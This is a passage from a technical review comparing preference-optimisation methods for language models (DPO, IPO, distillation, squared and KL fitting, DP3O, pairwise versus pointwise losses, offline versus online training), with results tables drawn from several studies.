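When shorter summaries won at least half the time, every method that used distillation beat both DPO and IPO by a statistically significant margin, and the ensemble generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distilled DPO with a single reward model did best, and it also beat DPO and IPO significantly. Neither result covers the 60% setting, which is closest to the natural rate of 61%, so the advantage of distillation is clearest where the data are skewed in either direction.

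The KL penalty alone did not produce these gains. Pessimistic DPO, which adds the penalty to plain DPO, had no advantage over the distillation methods, and Fisch and colleagues conclude that the distillation loss itself matters. This agrees with the earlier analysis that the penalty preserves the reference model's usual answers but provides no information about which new answers are good.

For the DPO variants and IPO, the best β fell as the share of longer winners rose. This may be because a policy should stay closer to its starting point when the preferences in the data conflict with the judge's, and can safely move further when they match. Tuning β on one mixture of pairs and reusing it on another would have put some methods at a disadvantage.

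The ensemble's success depends on knowing what the bias is, so the method offers less against a bias the developer doesn't suspect. Fisch and colleagues trained its five members on subsets in which longer summaries won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time, so some members were bound to have less length bias than a model trained on the full set. When they instead built an ensemble from several checkpoints of one reward model, they saw no gain. Rebalancing also reduces the amount of training data. If longer summaries win only 6,000 of the 30,000 pairs, a subset in which they win 80% can contain at most 7,500 pairs without repeats.

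On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, which were not artificially skewed, the differences almost disappeared. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble won 65.8% of comparisons with the starting model, distilled DPO won 65.6% and DPO won 64.2%. In direct comparisons, the ensemble beat DPO 49.7% to 46.9%, and distilled DPO and DPO each won 48.2% against each other. The remaining comparisons were ties.

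### Why the results for squared fitting differ

Squared fitting scored 7 to 10 points below DPO in NVIDIA's tests, matched it on ordinary dialogue at Google DeepMind, and outperformed it on skewed summaries. The experiments differ in several ways at once.

Bias in the data is the best-supported partial explanation, because Fisch and colleagues varied it while holding the rest of the set-up fixed. A separate reward model can improve on a skewed dataset. NVIDIA's pairs had little bias to correct, because they were the starting model's own responses to the kind of prompts used in the test, labelled by the final judge. This explains why squared fitting had no advantage in NVIDIA's tests, but not why it did so much worse.

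The rewards also came from different sources. Sun and colleagues fitted the true judge's scores, which should have favoured squared fitting, while Fisch and colleagues fitted a learned approximation. However, a learned reward model may give smoother scores with fewer extreme gaps, which would suit a squared loss. Fitting the squared loss offline to both kinds of score in the same experiment would test this directly. Sun and colleagues trained reward models on their preference data, but used them only for online training.

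The 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues adds some evidence here. On the relabelled dialogues described earlier, squared fitting used a learned reward model, while the reward model that had supplied the labels judged the results. All the policies were Pythia 2.8B models. Their own method, DP3O, mixes DPO with the KL loss. If p is the learned reward model's probability that the labelled winner is better, the training target is

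(1 − α)p + α,

where α = 1 gives DPO and α = 0 gives pure KL fitting. With p = 0.73 and α = 0.5, the target probability is 0.865, so the target for βΔ rises from 1 to about 1.9. At α = 0.5 or above, the target always favours the labelled winner, even if the reward model disagrees.

The table gives average win rates against the starting model and against the dataset's preferred responses. The last two columns show results for training with a share of the labels reversed.

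| Method | Clean labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Label smoothing | 54.7% | 42.3% | 37.5% |
| rDPO | 58.3% | 55.0% | 37.1% |
| Squared fitting | 64.6% | 55.3% | 37.8% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

Squared fitting was 1.3 points ahead of DPO with clean labels and 6.1 points ahead with 30% of the labels reversed. This supports the view that a separate reward model helps most when the preference data are misleading, whether through selection or errors. With 45% reversed, the labels contain so little information that all the offline methods do badly.

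DP3O did better than squared fitting in all three conditions, as KL fitting had in NVIDIA's tests. In a separate test, every value of α below 1 beat DPO. These figures need some caution because Zhang and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size for every method, rather than tuning each one separately, and the tables give no margins of error. Label smoothing scored 8.6 points below DPO on clean labels, which looks more like the result of an unsuitable setting than a property of the loss.

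Tuning could also explain part of the conflict between the two larger studies. Fisch and colleagues searched β from 0.01 to 100, and Sun and colleagues searched it from 0.003 to 0.1 for squared fitting. Their reward models had different scales, so the same β doesn't give the same target in both studies. Each group also used a single learning rate for these losses, although the squared loss and DPO have gradients of very different sizes. Nobody has rerun either experiment with the other's range of β.

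Model size is a less likely explanation. Squared fitting trailed DPO at both 8B and 70B in NVIDIA's tests. In larger runs by Zhang and colleagues on UltraFeedback, squared fitting's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was higher than DPO's with Mistral 7B (16.6% against 15.1%) but lower with Llama 3 8B (17.3% against 18.2%), though the two models are nearly the same size. The small PaLM model may still behave differently, since Fisch and colleagues tested only one size.

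No study isolates the effect of how pairs are chosen, which also differs between experiments. NVIDIA paired the best of several responses with a random one. This adds information under DPO, because every winner beat several other responses. Squared fitting uses only the two scores, however the pair was chosen. Repeating the NVIDIA experiment with two random responses per prompt would show how much of DPO's lead comes from the choice of pairs.

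### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned their methods the most thoroughly of the four studies compared here, using about 651 GPU-days. They mainly distinguish pairwise from pointwise losses, which is separate from the distinction between ranking and difference losses. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between two responses' scores. A pointwise loss pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down separately, each according to its own level. DPO is a ranking loss and distilled DPO is a difference loss, but both are pairwise. None of the eight methods in the study uses a reward model's scores.

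Suppose the winner has a score of 3 and the loser a score of 2. A pairwise logistic loss depends on the gap of 1, and pushes the winner up and the loser down with equal strength, 0.269. A pointwise logistic loss pushes the winner up with a strength of only 0.047, because its score is already high, and the loser down with a strength of 0.881. The pointwise loss therefore lowers the average of the two scores even though they are already in the right order, while the pairwise loss does not change the average.

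For the main experiments, they trained each model first on UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations, and then on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They tried at least six values of β for every method and usually several learning rates. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, using each method's best β.

| Method | Type | Arena-Hard win rate | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5% | 1.0 |
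| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9% | 0.5 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1% | 0.001 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0% | 0.003 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3% | 0.003 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2% | 0.0003 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1% | 0.0003 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5% | 0.1 |

Each win rate has a margin of error of 1.5 to 2 points, so neighbouring methods are hard to separate, but all four pairwise methods did better than all four pointwise ones. Of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, the actual division gave the largest difference, for a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. The same held for the other measures with this model, and Mistral 7B showed the same separation. Each pairwise method's three best runs also averaged higher on AlpacaEval 2 than any pointwise method's three best, so the result did not depend on one lucky setting.

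Pairwise and pointwise methods did about equally well elsewhere. On Reddit summaries with Llama 3.2 3B, seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons, and ASFT won 87.2%. The same 3B model gave mixed results on UltraFeedback. On mathematics problems, which need no judge, pairwise methods matched or exceeded pointwise ones with Qwen 2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. When the researchers plotted quality against KL for Llama 3.1 8B, pairwise methods reached higher values, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the advantage at equal KL is less certain than the table of best scores suggests.

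In their explanation, the average score a model gives to all responses to a prompt can vary between prompts. Pointwise training uses some of the model's capacity to change these averages, while pairwise training can use that capacity to correct pairs that are still in the wrong order. On an easy task the model has capacity for both, and on a very hard one it can't fix the difficult pairs anyway, so the difference should appear only at intermediate difficulty. The results fit this explanation, and controlled toy experiments support it. But the summaries, the 3B model and the 8B model cover only a few levels of difficulty, and it is easy to fit an explanation to so few points after seeing them.

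Methods that hold absolute probabilities in place to stop log-probabilities from falling may do worse than well-tuned pairwise losses. In this comparison, Cal-DPO, which gives each response its own target, scored 3.8 points lower than DPO on Arena-Hard.

The near tie between DPO and IPO shows that a squared loss need not do worse than a logistic one, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a policy actually reaches its targets. In the original form used here, IPO with β = 0.001 has a target log-ratio gap of 500. If training takes a pair to a gap of 50, the gradient with respect to the gap is still 90% of its initial size under IPO and about 93% under DPO at β = 0.003. Over that range, the two losses behave almost the same way, and IPO's finite target hardly matters. The near tie did not hold in the less thoroughly tuned runs of Zhang and colleagues, where IPO was 3 to 4 points behind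 DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

### The gap between offline and online training

In NVIDIA's tests, generating fresh responses during training (online training) mattered more than the choice among the best offline losses. With four responses per prompt and the true judge's scores, switching from offline to online training improved KL fitting by 8.4 points at 8B and 8.6 at 70B. The 70B online runs used at most 250 batches of 64 prompts, or 13% of an epoch, while the offline runs used the full set.

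Squared fitting gained even more at 8B, rising from 60.1% offline to 77.9% online. It was 10.1 points behind KL fitting offline but only 0.7 behind online, which suggests that its offline weakness comes partly from how it interacts with a fixed set of responses. At 70B it gained just 2.4 points, but several of its online runs crashed, so that figure may reflect instability more than the method's limit.

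The advantage depended on having the true judge available during training. When Sun and colleagues instead optimised against a reward model trained on the preference data, both online methods fell to 57.3% at 8B and about 53% at 70B, barely better than the starting model. These figures are from the checkpoints that scored highest under the true judge. The learned reward kept rising while the true judge's score fell. Offline DPO reached 70.5% and 81.7% using the same preference data.

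Repeated offline training can recover much of the online advantage. After each round, the current policy writes new responses, the judge scores them, and the policy becomes the reference model for the next round. With KL fitting at 70B, the win rate on user prompts developed as follows:

| Round | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 88.3% |
| 3 | 90.3% | 90.1% |

By the third round, the two were equal on these prompts, though online training still led on AlpacaEval by 93.8% to 92.2%. The later rounds also added new prompts and reset the reference model, which lets the policy move further from its starting point, so the gain combines fresher responses with more data and a larger KL budget. Sun and colleagues argue that a few large rounds give the policy less opportunity to exploit a reward model than continuous online training does. The responses can also be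 generated in parallel.

Online training's advantage is harder to explain when online and offline methods start from the same fixed set of comparisons. A reward model trained on those comparisons adds no information to them, so in principle new text labelled by that model should add none either. Tang and co-authors examined the gap in another 2024 paper, *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*. According to Zhang and colleagues, it tested explanations based on the data, the optimisation, the loss function and scale, but overlooked the quality of the reward model.

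Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the separate reward model, which judged responses better than the policy's implicit reward in their earlier test. The earlier table gives a rough estimate of its contribution. On clean labels, iterative DPO was 9.4 points ahead of offline DPO. DP3O, which used the same kind of reward model but generated no new responses, closed about half of that gap (4.7 points). By average gain in the judge's score, it closed about a third, with gains of 1.22 for offline DPO, 1.39 for DP3O and 1.71 for iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, which seems generous, though it took 1.55 hours to train instead of 2.67.

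The rest of the gap plausibly comes from the new responses. After its first round, iterative DPO had an average win rate of 41.2%, well below offline DPO, although it already had the separate reward model. Its win rate rose to 61.8% after the second round and 72.7% after the third, as the policy learned from its own improved responses. Each round normally uses only part of the prompts, so the first-round figure also reflects less training. A run that used all the prompts in every round would separate the effect of new responses from that of more training.

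Iterative training with a learned reward model worked here, although online training failed in NVIDIA's tests, so using a learned reward model does not always lead to failure. The reward model's accuracy seems to be decisive. With 30% of the labels reversed, iterative DPO did worse than DP3O. With 45% reversed, iterative DPO's average win rate fell from 19.3% after the first round to 11.3% after the third, because each round trained the policy further on the reward model's mistakes.
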